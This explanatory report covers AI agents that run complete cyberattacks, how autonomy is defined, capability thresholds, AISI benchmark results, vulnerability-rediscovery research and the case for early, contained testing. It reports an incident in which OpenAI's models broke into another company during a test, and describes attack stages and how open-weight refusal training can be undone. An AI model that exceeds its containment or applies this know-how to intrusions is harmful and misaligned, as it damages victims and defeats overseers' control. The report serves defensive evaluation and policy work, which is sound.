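# AI systems that carry out complete cyberattacks, and the case for testing them early

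## What a complete cyberattack is, and what is claimed about AI

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or misuse a computer system without permission from the people who run it. Most serious attacks are intrusions, in which the attacker gets into an organisation's network, works through it for hours or months, and then steals data or does damage. For decades people made the decisions in an intrusion, even when scripts did the repetitive work. AI systems have begun to make those decisions, and security companies now report attacks in which AI made nearly all of them. The same abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses, so AI developers and governments want to measure these abilities before attackers have them. How much has changed depends on what counts as a complete attack and what counts as an autonomous one.

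### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder rarely gets what they want in one move. Security specialists speak of a kill chain, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains as the sequence of steps an attacker must take to develop and carry out an attack. (The Forum is an association of large AI developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

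A cyberattack can be divided into stages in several ways. ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, lists 15 goals an attacker may have. Some come in a rough order, from gathering information about a target to stealing or destroying its data. Others last through the whole intrusion, such as staying hidden and keeping in contact with the machines under the attacker's control. The number of goals depends on how MITRE groups them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that in April the old goal of evading defences was split into two, hiding from them and breaking them. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for ordinary businesses, uses four stages. Five are enough here: choosing a target, getting in, gaining privileges, moving between machines, and taking data or causing damage.

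In an invented example, an extortion gang looks for a business that holds private records and would pay to keep them private. It examines several dozen from the outside and chooses Larkfield Dental, a chain of clinics whose online booking site runs on out-of-date software. The gang uses a flaw in that software to get onto the web server. This access is of little use at first, because the booking program has few privileges (the permissions a computer grants to an account) and the server holds only appointment times. So the gang obtains administrator rights on the server and from there reaches the machine where Larkfield keeps its patient files. It copies the files and demands money.

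An end-to-end attack is an intrusion that goes through every stage, from finding a target or an entry point to reaching the final objective. If the gang had got no further than the web server, Larkfield would have faced some disruption, but its patients' private information would have stayed private. Completing every stage is also harder than completing any one of them. An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of five stages, and no second tries, gets through all five only about 59% of the time. Skill at single hacking tasks is therefore weak evidence of skill at whole attacks, and for some time AI systems were much better at single tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, attributed the limits on autonomous attacks to unreliability over long sequences. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the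 operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

The flaw in Larkfield's booking software is a vulnerability, a weakness in software or in how it is set up that an intruder can use to break in. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only those who install it. Many people install patches late or haphazardly, and nobody had installed the one that would have fixed Larkfield's software. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2022* (2022) noted that many attackers use flaws already publicly disclosed, and found that 39% of British businesses had a policy for managing patches.

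A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even a careful clinic has no patch to install. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-days by AI as a major warning sign. Sources define the term differently, which alone can make two honest counts of zero-days differ. SC Magazine's *Zero Day* uses it only for flaws the developer does not know about, while the American standards agency NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, distinguishes exploits that appear before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, and before the public knows.

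### AI agents and dual use

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. The software around the model gives it the goal and access to tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next command. This loop can repeat thousands of times.

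Attackers have long automated their work with scripts, but a script follows a path set in advance. Google's analysts, quoted by Gizmodo in September 2026, distinguished this kind of automation from systems that reason through a complex task and make decisions as it unfolds. Sellers of security products blur this distinction. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) warns that an organisation which buys an "autonomous" tool that is only automated may cut back human oversight when it is most needed, because adversaries look for situations the tool's programming does not cover.

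Nearly everything an agent can do in this field is dual-use, meaning it can serve both attack and defence. Suppose a tool reads the code of Larkfield's booking software and reports a flaw that nobody had noticed. The software's maker could use that report to patch the flaw, and the gang could use the same report to break in. The skills used in later stages of an attack also have lawful uses, since companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and explain how they did it, though fewer people have an honest reason to want those skills.

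Dual use makes it harder to design safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop people from misusing a model. A request to find the weak point in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or from a thief, so blocking such requests also takes a useful tool away from the maker.

Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, explains how closed and open-weight models differ in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it themselves. This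 lets users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on it staying the same. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user or withdraw it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection, though people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily.

### Four questions about autonomy

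In the simplest sense, a cyberattack is "autonomous" if AI carries it out without human direction after the first instruction. In practice, people use the word for quite different arrangements, so two writers can agree on almost every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an attack "largely executed without human intervention", and said in the same sentence that human operators had selected the targets. The trade publication Security Affairs, in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, called the attack "hybrid" because people had a part in choosing targets, setting objectives and making strategic decisions. The descriptions differ because Anthropic was referring to who carried out the work and Security Affairs to who was in charge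 of it.

Four questions pull these meanings apart:

1. Who chose the target?
2. Who directed the steps?
3. Did people step in along the way?
4. Did the attack succeed?

If the gang in the Larkfield example had an AI agent, it could name the clinics and tell the agent to fetch the patient files, give it a list of fifty businesses and let it pick the weakest, or ask only for money. The agent's technical work could be the same in all three cases, but the gang makes fewer of the choices in each successive case, so attacking many victims at once takes less human labour. Some writers treat the degree of human choice as decisive. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which deals with weapons that states deploy, counts a system as autonomous only if it selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions without a person approving each engagement in real time. It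 excludes three incidents because a human authorised the individual actions.

AI models can also attack a target that no person chose. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno observes that people may supply an underlying objective while models carry out most of the attack on their own, in pursuit of something their operators never intended. Musheno's example is the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test. A model's capability is separate from its intent, because a model can be dangerous when it obeys a criminal, and not every disobedient model is dangerous.

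Directing the steps means deciding what to do next, such as which machine to try or whether to give up on one approach and look for another. Stepping in covers everything else people do after the start, such as approving an action, correcting a mistake or restarting an agent that has stalled. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) separates a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from one "on the loop", who sets limits in advance and supervises. People who hear about an action only afterwards, or never, are out of the loop. According to the paper, most disputes about human oversight are about which of the first two arrangements somebody means.

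The AI's share of the work is not enough to establish whether it carried out a complete attack. Anthropic put that share at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign, but the remaining 10 to 20 percent may have included every important decision. Reports also generalize from parts of an attack to the whole. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy*, the September 2026 report that Gizmodo quoted, described "highly autonomous systems" that needed no human oversight. Yet Google had not seen a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. These statements can both be true if only parts of the operation were autonomous.

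Success also needs to be defined carefully. An agent that only gets onto Larkfield's web server has completed one stage of the attack but has not extorted the company. An agent that steals the files from a laboratory copy of Larkfield's network has shown that it can do the steps, but not that it could do them while somebody was watching the alarms. A failed attack on a real company still shows that criminals are willing to let an agent run unattended.

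Researchers have proposed finer ways to classify autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a ladder of five levels, from AI as a tool to fully autonomous AI, and adds that most agents are not fully autonomous. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) objects to a single ladder because autonomy varies along at least five dimensions: how long the task lasts, how many kinds of action the system can take, how open its surroundings are, how much authority it holds, and whether it can create further agents. That seems right, though published accounts of attacks seldom give enough detail to assess all five. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses a more practical rule, classifying each incident by the authority the AI exercised and ignoring what the product's maker advertised. It rates a coding agent that issued several consequential commands without approval as semi-autonomous, because the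 agent did so within a task that a user had delegated. An agent that a gang sent to fetch one company's files might get the same rating, however little the gang did afterwards.

### The claim, and who makes it

Three groups claim that AI agents can increasingly carry out all the stages of an attack alone. Each relies on a different kind of evidence.

AI developers set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which contain thresholds, or levels of ability at which a company promises further tests or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found in February 2026 that its members had converged on two: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a system that can execute an end-to-end attack without human intervention. The wording still differed between companies. As of January 2026, Meta's threshold was the automated end-to-end compromise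 of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. A model could meet OpenAI's "High" level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, while the "Critical" level included devising and executing novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's threshold did not mention autonomy and was based on how much a model adds to the expected harm from severe attacks. A threshold describes an ability that would be alarming, and does not by itself show that any model has reached it. The Forum also concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, so each company has to judge for itself what "well-protected" means.

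AISI's evidence comes from testing. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. AISI also runs models through whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or measuring attacks. The attacks it calls "end-to-end" cover less than the one in the Larkfield story. They begin at initial network access, so the model doesn't choose a victim, and as of July 2026 the ranges had no active defenders.

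Threat-intelligence teams, the analysts who study attackers from the traces they leave, report on attacks against real victims, and their position changed quickly during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by general-purpose AI in the real world. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) announced one. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attack had no human in the loop at any stage. Eight days later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, described campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools.

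The claim that AI can carry out complete cyberattacks does not imply that it matches the best human intruders, though some researchers expect that it will. Writers at Just Security use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run whole campaigns at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. An agent that broke into a poorly secured dental clinic from start to finish would have carried out a complete attack, but it could still be far below that level.

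There is also disagreement about which threat to emphasize. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* was written in 2026, after Anthropic had announced a model that found and exploited zero-days by itself. It calls the fear of AI-driven attacks understandable but misplaced, and says the urgent problem is generative AI speeding up the methods attackers already use. Google's November report makes it hard to defend calling the fear misplaced. The point about speed still holds, because Larkfield would lose its files just as surely to a person with a fast AI assistant.

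The same developers and institutes use this claim to argue for testing early. If a model's abilities can help both attackers and defenders, they argue, somebody should measure those abilities before the model is released. The tests should take place under containment, meaning measures that keep the model from reaching outside systems. Defenders then get a head start, which is the time between when they can use a capability and when attackers have an equivalent one. AISI calls this "preparation time", and CSIS says policy should aim to let defenders deploy such AI before attackers do.

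## The argument for testing early, and its premises

The argument for testing early has four premises:

1. The capability will arrive anyway, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Testing reveals it before attackers have it.
3. Defenders can turn the warning into fixes or safeguards in time.
4. Testing does less harm than it prevents.

The argument needs all four premises. Even a test that measures a model's abilities exactly protects nobody if the people who run vulnerable software never install the resulting patches. Researchers have studied this step from warning to fix the longest. Twenty years before AI agents could find flaws, they were already debating whether finding them first was worthwhile.

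### Arrival and warning

The claim that the capability will arrive anyway rests mainly on how closely AI developers follow one another. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with hacking abilities like those of the newest American ones or will have them in just under a year. AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI plans on the same assumption, writing in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it expects misuse to be possible with any leading model in the industry and that it prepares for each new model as though it could reach the "High" level of its safety framework.

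A sceptic can object that "anyway" treats developers' choices as inevitable. Developers learn from those ahead of them, so one that pushes ahead may bring these capabilities sooner for everyone and then treat their arrival date as fixed. This is a fair objection to building such models, but a weaker one to testing them. Once a model exists, its capabilities are the same whether or not anybody has measured them, and a developer that doesn't test may release something dangerous by mistake.

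Testing gives a warning only if attackers cannot already use the same abilities. AISI describes its "preparation time" as "a window for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems", in which they can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This assumes that the closed model's safeguards work. If criminals can get round them on the day of release, defenders have only the time before release to prepare. That is a reason to test before release, since a later test may measure abilities that attackers already have.

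The test also has to reveal what the model can do. A model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with better tools or a larger token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt). AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

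### Who should get the capability first

If there is a head start, somebody has to decide who gets to use it. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed what it calls differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes this as shaping who can use AI with hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

The report describes three approaches, which become more restrictive as the risk rises. Under "Promote Access", for lower-risk abilities, developers make a tool openly available and encourage people to adopt it. "Manage Access", for medium-risk abilities, means controlled distribution with priority for certain defenders. "Deny by Default" applies to the most dangerous abilities. Even then, the report recommends giving some defenders access, because they need to prepare for adversaries who will gain similar abilities. If a developer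 withheld its model from everyone, criminals wouldn't have it for a while, but defenders couldn't use that time to prepare with it.

The case for intervening at all depends on what would happen otherwise. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that malicious users may adopt AI faster than defenders do. This is plausible because a hospital has to check that a new security tool won't interrupt treatment, while a gang attacking the hospital can try whatever it likes. If both got the same model on the same day, the gang would probably use it first.

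R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that there is a more effective strategy than giving different users different tiers of access. On this view, AI hasn't changed the basic problem, which is that software has bugs and defenders must find and patch them before somebody exploits them. Early access is one way to do that, so this view conflicts less with the case for early access than it seems to. The disagreement is about where the effort should go. Access to a better flaw-finder will not help defenders much if they already know of more flaws than they can fix.

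### Whether finding flaws first helps

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) showed that when a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program, the case for reporting it so that the maker can fix it is less obvious than it looks.

If the researcher reports the flaw, the maker releases a patch and everyone learns of the problem, attackers included. The attackers then break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Rescorla calls the cost of these intrusions the public cost. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no intrusions at all. But an attacker may find the same flaw independently and use it in secret, which adds a private cost. Eventually somebody notices, the maker releases a patch, and the public cost follows as before. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Reporting it lowers the expected cost of intrusions only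 if

*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

When *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones for reporting to be worthwhile. When *p* is 50%, they would only have to do more damage than the public ones. A low rediscovery rate therefore weakens the argument for testing early, because fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no attacks, and the patch reveals the flaw to attackers.

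If people were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate of new discoveries in a program should fall as the program ages. Rescorla examined four operating systems and found no clear fall. In a wider set of 1,391 flaws, analysed on assumptions that favoured disclosure, the half-life of the flaws was about 2.5 years at best. If the supply is that large, two people searching separately will seldom find the same flaw. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show finding and disclosing flaws to be worth the effort, but also called the data poor and noted that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without revealing it.

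Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered with better data. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, through 7.5 years of changes to its code. Of these flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which suggests that the supply was running down. It ran down slowly, though, since half of the old flaws that were eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. They also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports would also fall if people looked less. A longer follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their finding. It found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable over 22 years, and the Firefox browser over nine.

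A shrinking supply of flaws shows that finding them improves the software, but not that attackers would have found the same ones. To test that, other researchers counted rediscoveries directly. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one finder. Two larger studies came out within days of each other in 2017. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reported RAND Corporation research on a private group's collection of exploits. The researchers used the collection as a stand-in for a state's secret arsenal and counted how often somebody else found one of its flaws and made it public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted serious flaws that two or more parties had separately reported to a program's maker.

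| Study | Flaws | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Ablon | 207 flaws with exploits, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days; 5.7% in a year; 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 2,679 | 12.7% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

The RAND flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. Ablon pointed out that this may be because flaws are either so numerous that removing one hardly matters or so hard to find that few people come across the same one. Either would be a reason for a government to keep a flaw for its own use. But Ablon also noted that even a small chance that an enemy knows of the same flaw may be too great a risk.

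Herr and colleagues thought RAND's rates were too low. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, while RAND's figure for 90 days was under 1%. Part of the gap arises because a group that collects exploits for secret use wants flaws that others will miss, while the public reports include many that are easier to find.

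Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, hardly anyone bothers to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could count only what happened before then. Records were also patchy. Two teams found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one of them. As for RAND, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that the study measured how often secret flaws became public, when critics of government secrecy mostly want to know how often rival spies find them. (The "VEP" is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it.)

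None of these rates should be read as the *p* in Rescorla's formula. They count rediscovery by anyone, and many of the second finders were honest researchers. They also date from before AI agents could search for flaws, when people did the work with conventional tools.

### When both sides use similar AI models

On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon argued to Rescorla that people experienced in a field tend to think alike, so they should tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this did not follow. Two auditors with the same training may still start in different places and notice different things.

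Simon's argument is stronger for AI because thousands of people can run the same model, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same public code and writing about security. If a model finds a particular flaw in a program on most attempts, nearly everyone who uses it to examine that program will find the flaw. Herr and colleagues noted a similar effect with conventional software tools, observing that people often rediscover flaws by using similar or identical tools, and that a widely available tool is more likely to end up with malicious users.

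AI could also raise the rediscovery rate by finding more flaws. Rescorla reasoned that the chance of a second discovery can be no higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find. When people find 5% of the flaws in a program, two independent searches will rarely overlap. If AI finds 60% of them, the overlap will be large even if each search is random. On the other hand, AI might expose many flaws that nobody could have found before, and because each search is partly random, two users might find different ones. I expect the effects that raise the rate to be larger, but the old studies are not enough to settle the question.

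A higher rediscovery rate makes it more useful to fix flaws first but leaves less time to do so. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. A defender who found a flaw in the first week of a six-month head start could not count on having the rest of that time to fix it.

### A head start in numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how finding, patching and installing combine.

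Suppose that the software used by a large company contains 10,000 flaws that an AI agent could find. Defenders get the agent six months before attackers do. In that time they find 80% of the flaws, the makers patch 50% of those, and the company installs 40% of the patches. The steps multiply:

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1,600 flaws closed.

When the head start ends, 8,400 are still open. Making each step perfect in turn, while leaving the others unchanged, shows which one matters most.

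| Invented case | Found | Patched | Installed | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 40% | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| Defenders find everything | 100% | 50% | 40% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Makers patch everything found | 80% | 100% | 40% | 3,200 | 6,800 |
| Company installs every patch | 80% | 50% | 100% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Finding more of the flaws closes only 400 more of them, while installing every fix closes 2,400 more. Installation is the weakest step in this example, so it has the most room for improvement. If defenders found only 5% of the flaws, finding them would be the weakest step, and a better AI model would help a lot.

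Some of the 8,400 open flaws are more dangerous than others. Defenders never found 2,000 of them. They found another 4,000 that the makers have not patched, and these stay secret as long as nobody leaks them. The last 2,400 have patches that the company has not installed. An attacker can compare the old software with the patched version to work out what was fixed, so these flaws may be easier to exploit than they were before the head start began. A programme that produces patches faster than people can install them could leave some users worse off for a time.

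Rediscovery also affects the result. Suppose attackers later find 500 flaws. If these are a random selection from the 10,000, the company will have closed about 80 of them. If attackers find only flaws that defenders have also found, it will have closed about 100. The difference is small because defenders found most of the flaws. If they had found only 5%, the company would have closed about 5 in the first case and 100 in the second, and nearly all the benefit of the head start would depend on attackers and defenders finding the same flaws.

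### Why attack may gain before defence

Better AI gives both sides more ability to search, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this question with simple mathematical models of conflict, including one of ground invasions and one of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both models, increases in investment by the two sides favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. The paper calls this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling" and suggests that it may help explain the effects of AI that scales up existing abilities.

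Simple arithmetic shows how more searching can first help attackers and then help defenders. We again use the 10,000 flaws, with attackers and defenders each finding the same share at random, and assume for now that defenders close every flaw they find. When each side finds 10%, attackers find 1,000 flaws, but defenders have closed 100 of them, leaving 900 usable. When each side finds 50%, attackers can use 2,500. At 90%, the number falls back to 900, because defenders have closed 8,100 of the 9,000 flaws that attackers find.

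The second half of this pattern depends on how many flaws defenders fix after finding them. In the company's case, patching and installation together closed only 20% of the flaws that defenders found. At that rate, attackers can use 980 flaws when each side finds 10% of all flaws, 4,500 at 50% and 7,380 at 90%. In this simple version, the number eventually falls only if defenders close more than half of the flaws they find.

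Stronger models alone will not give defenders the advantage. Somebody also has to repair the software quickly, and attackers may gain most in the months before that happens. I think this is the main crux for anyone who hopes that AI will favour defence in the end. A head start is useful because it lets defenders make progress before attackers do.

### Objections

Attackers can learn what is possible from a published test result. Someone who hears that an AI agent has broken into a realistic network knows that it is worth trying, and may redirect money to it. The usual reply is that testers can publish the level of ability without the method. Older work by Browne and colleagues, cited by Rescorla, gives this some support. They found that attackers made relatively little use of a flaw when only a description was available, and far more once there were tools to exploit it. But AI may narrow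 this difference, since an agent can help turn a description into a tool. Testers therefore have more reason to withhold technical details, though it is hard to see how defenders could prepare for an ability kept entirely secret.

Tests can also do harm directly, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026. Proponents reply that better containment can prevent this, and that the same model would be more dangerous if people used it untested. This reply is reasonable only if testers do contain their models. Harm from an accident during a test counts against the benefits of testing, just as harm from a criminal's attack would.

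A more practical worry is that the warning will not reach the people who have to patch. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may lack the tools and expertise to respond, even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI. The researchers who proposed differential access share this concern. In Lawfare, they compared Anthropic's restricted Project Glasswing with OpenAI's broader programme and found that neither had a concrete strategy for the organisations that most need help.

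A partial reply is that a dental clinic such as Larkfield does not need its own AI model, or even to have heard about the test, if the maker of its booking software fixes the flaw and the update installs itself. One repair to widely used software can protect thousands of organisations. Rescorla argued similarly in 2004 that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive by reducing the number of machines left vulnerable. A fix does little for Larkfield, however, if its software is too old to receive updates. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programmes important but limited, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

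Finally, developers gain publicity from alarming results, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. Readers have reason to be suspicious when a company presents such a warning alongside a product. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI reported that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, then described Aardvark, its own tool for finding and fixing flaws.

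A commercial motive does not make the scores false, and developers also have reasons to play down results, since a dangerous one can trigger commitments in their safety frameworks. Independent testing is the better response to suspicion about developers' scores. AISI sells no models, so when its measurements agree with a developer's, the developer's interest in publicity matters much less.

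## Laboratory tests of single hacking skills

Most published figures on AI and hacking come from small exercises that test one or two skills at a time. The most common kind is the capture-the-flag task, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. A tester could turn Larkfield's booking site into such a task by copying it onto an isolated machine, leaving the flaw in place, and putting a random string in a file that only an administrator can open. The agent gets the site's address and a command line. A program marks the attempt as a success if the agent submits the right string, so nobody has to read what the agent did.

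Human hackers compete on tasks like these, so AI systems can be roughly compared with them. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite competitions. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

A model's score depends on how many attempts count. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the usual measure, pass@k, as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 67% figure is relevant to a criminal who can keep retrying unnoticed, and the 20% figure to one whose first failure sets off an alarm. AISI's charts of hacking skill show the average over all attempts,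 which corresponds to the 20% figure.

### AISI's tasks

AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks that cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI compares new models with old ones on 70 of these tasks, sorted by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

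| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models improved gradually on the easier tasks and much faster on the hardest. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks took two years to rise from roughly 10% to 50%. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The expert scores are based on few tasks, so in the 70-task subset, solving one more or one fewer expert task changes the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

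### The cyber time horizon

Four levels of difficulty measure ability only coarsely, so AISI also estimates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

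AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model would solve about four in five tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, and a smaller share of longer ones. The model itself might take two minutes or two hours. The horizon would change with a different token budget, and it applies only to tasks like those in the suite. Even for those tasks it is an average, because models fail at some things that people do quickly and easily do others that take people hours.

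In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model changes the faster estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derived a similar figure, 4.2 months, from data on software engineering tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit.

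Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. With so few failures, AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the models began to fail. AISI left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

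### Why a token limit understates ability

AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable over time, and acknowledges that it makes models look weaker than they are. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million limit, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

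A limit does the most damage to scores on long tasks. The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July. A task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work costs millions, and a week's work runs into billions. The longest tasks therefore hit the limit first, and those are the tasks that could have shown a long time horizon. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. (In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the higher figure probably depends on extending the curve past the data.)

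Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit understates the newest models' abilities the most and makes progress look slower. Across models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For scale, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every three months if it grew 60% faster.

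AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. These checks carry no risk of detection in a laboratory, but defenders of a real network might notice each one. A laboratory score at 50 million tokens may therefore overstate how well an agent that depends on trial and error would do in a real attack.

### Triggering a flaw: CyberGym

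Capture-the-flag tasks are mostly artificial puzzles, so *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a program's code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The scoring program then checks that the input crashes the old version but not the patched one, which confirms that the agent triggered the described flaw.

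The test has four levels of help. The lowest gives the agent no description, so it has to find a flaw by itself. The highest includes the patch, which an attacker also has once an update is out. The standard level gives only a description, and the task is still difficult, since human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports. The test covers only errors in how programs handle memory, mainly in C and C++ software.

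In 2025 the best agents succeeded on CyberGym about 20% of the time. By June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorized security work, had reached 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Scores can't rise much further. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and it considers the test essentially saturated.

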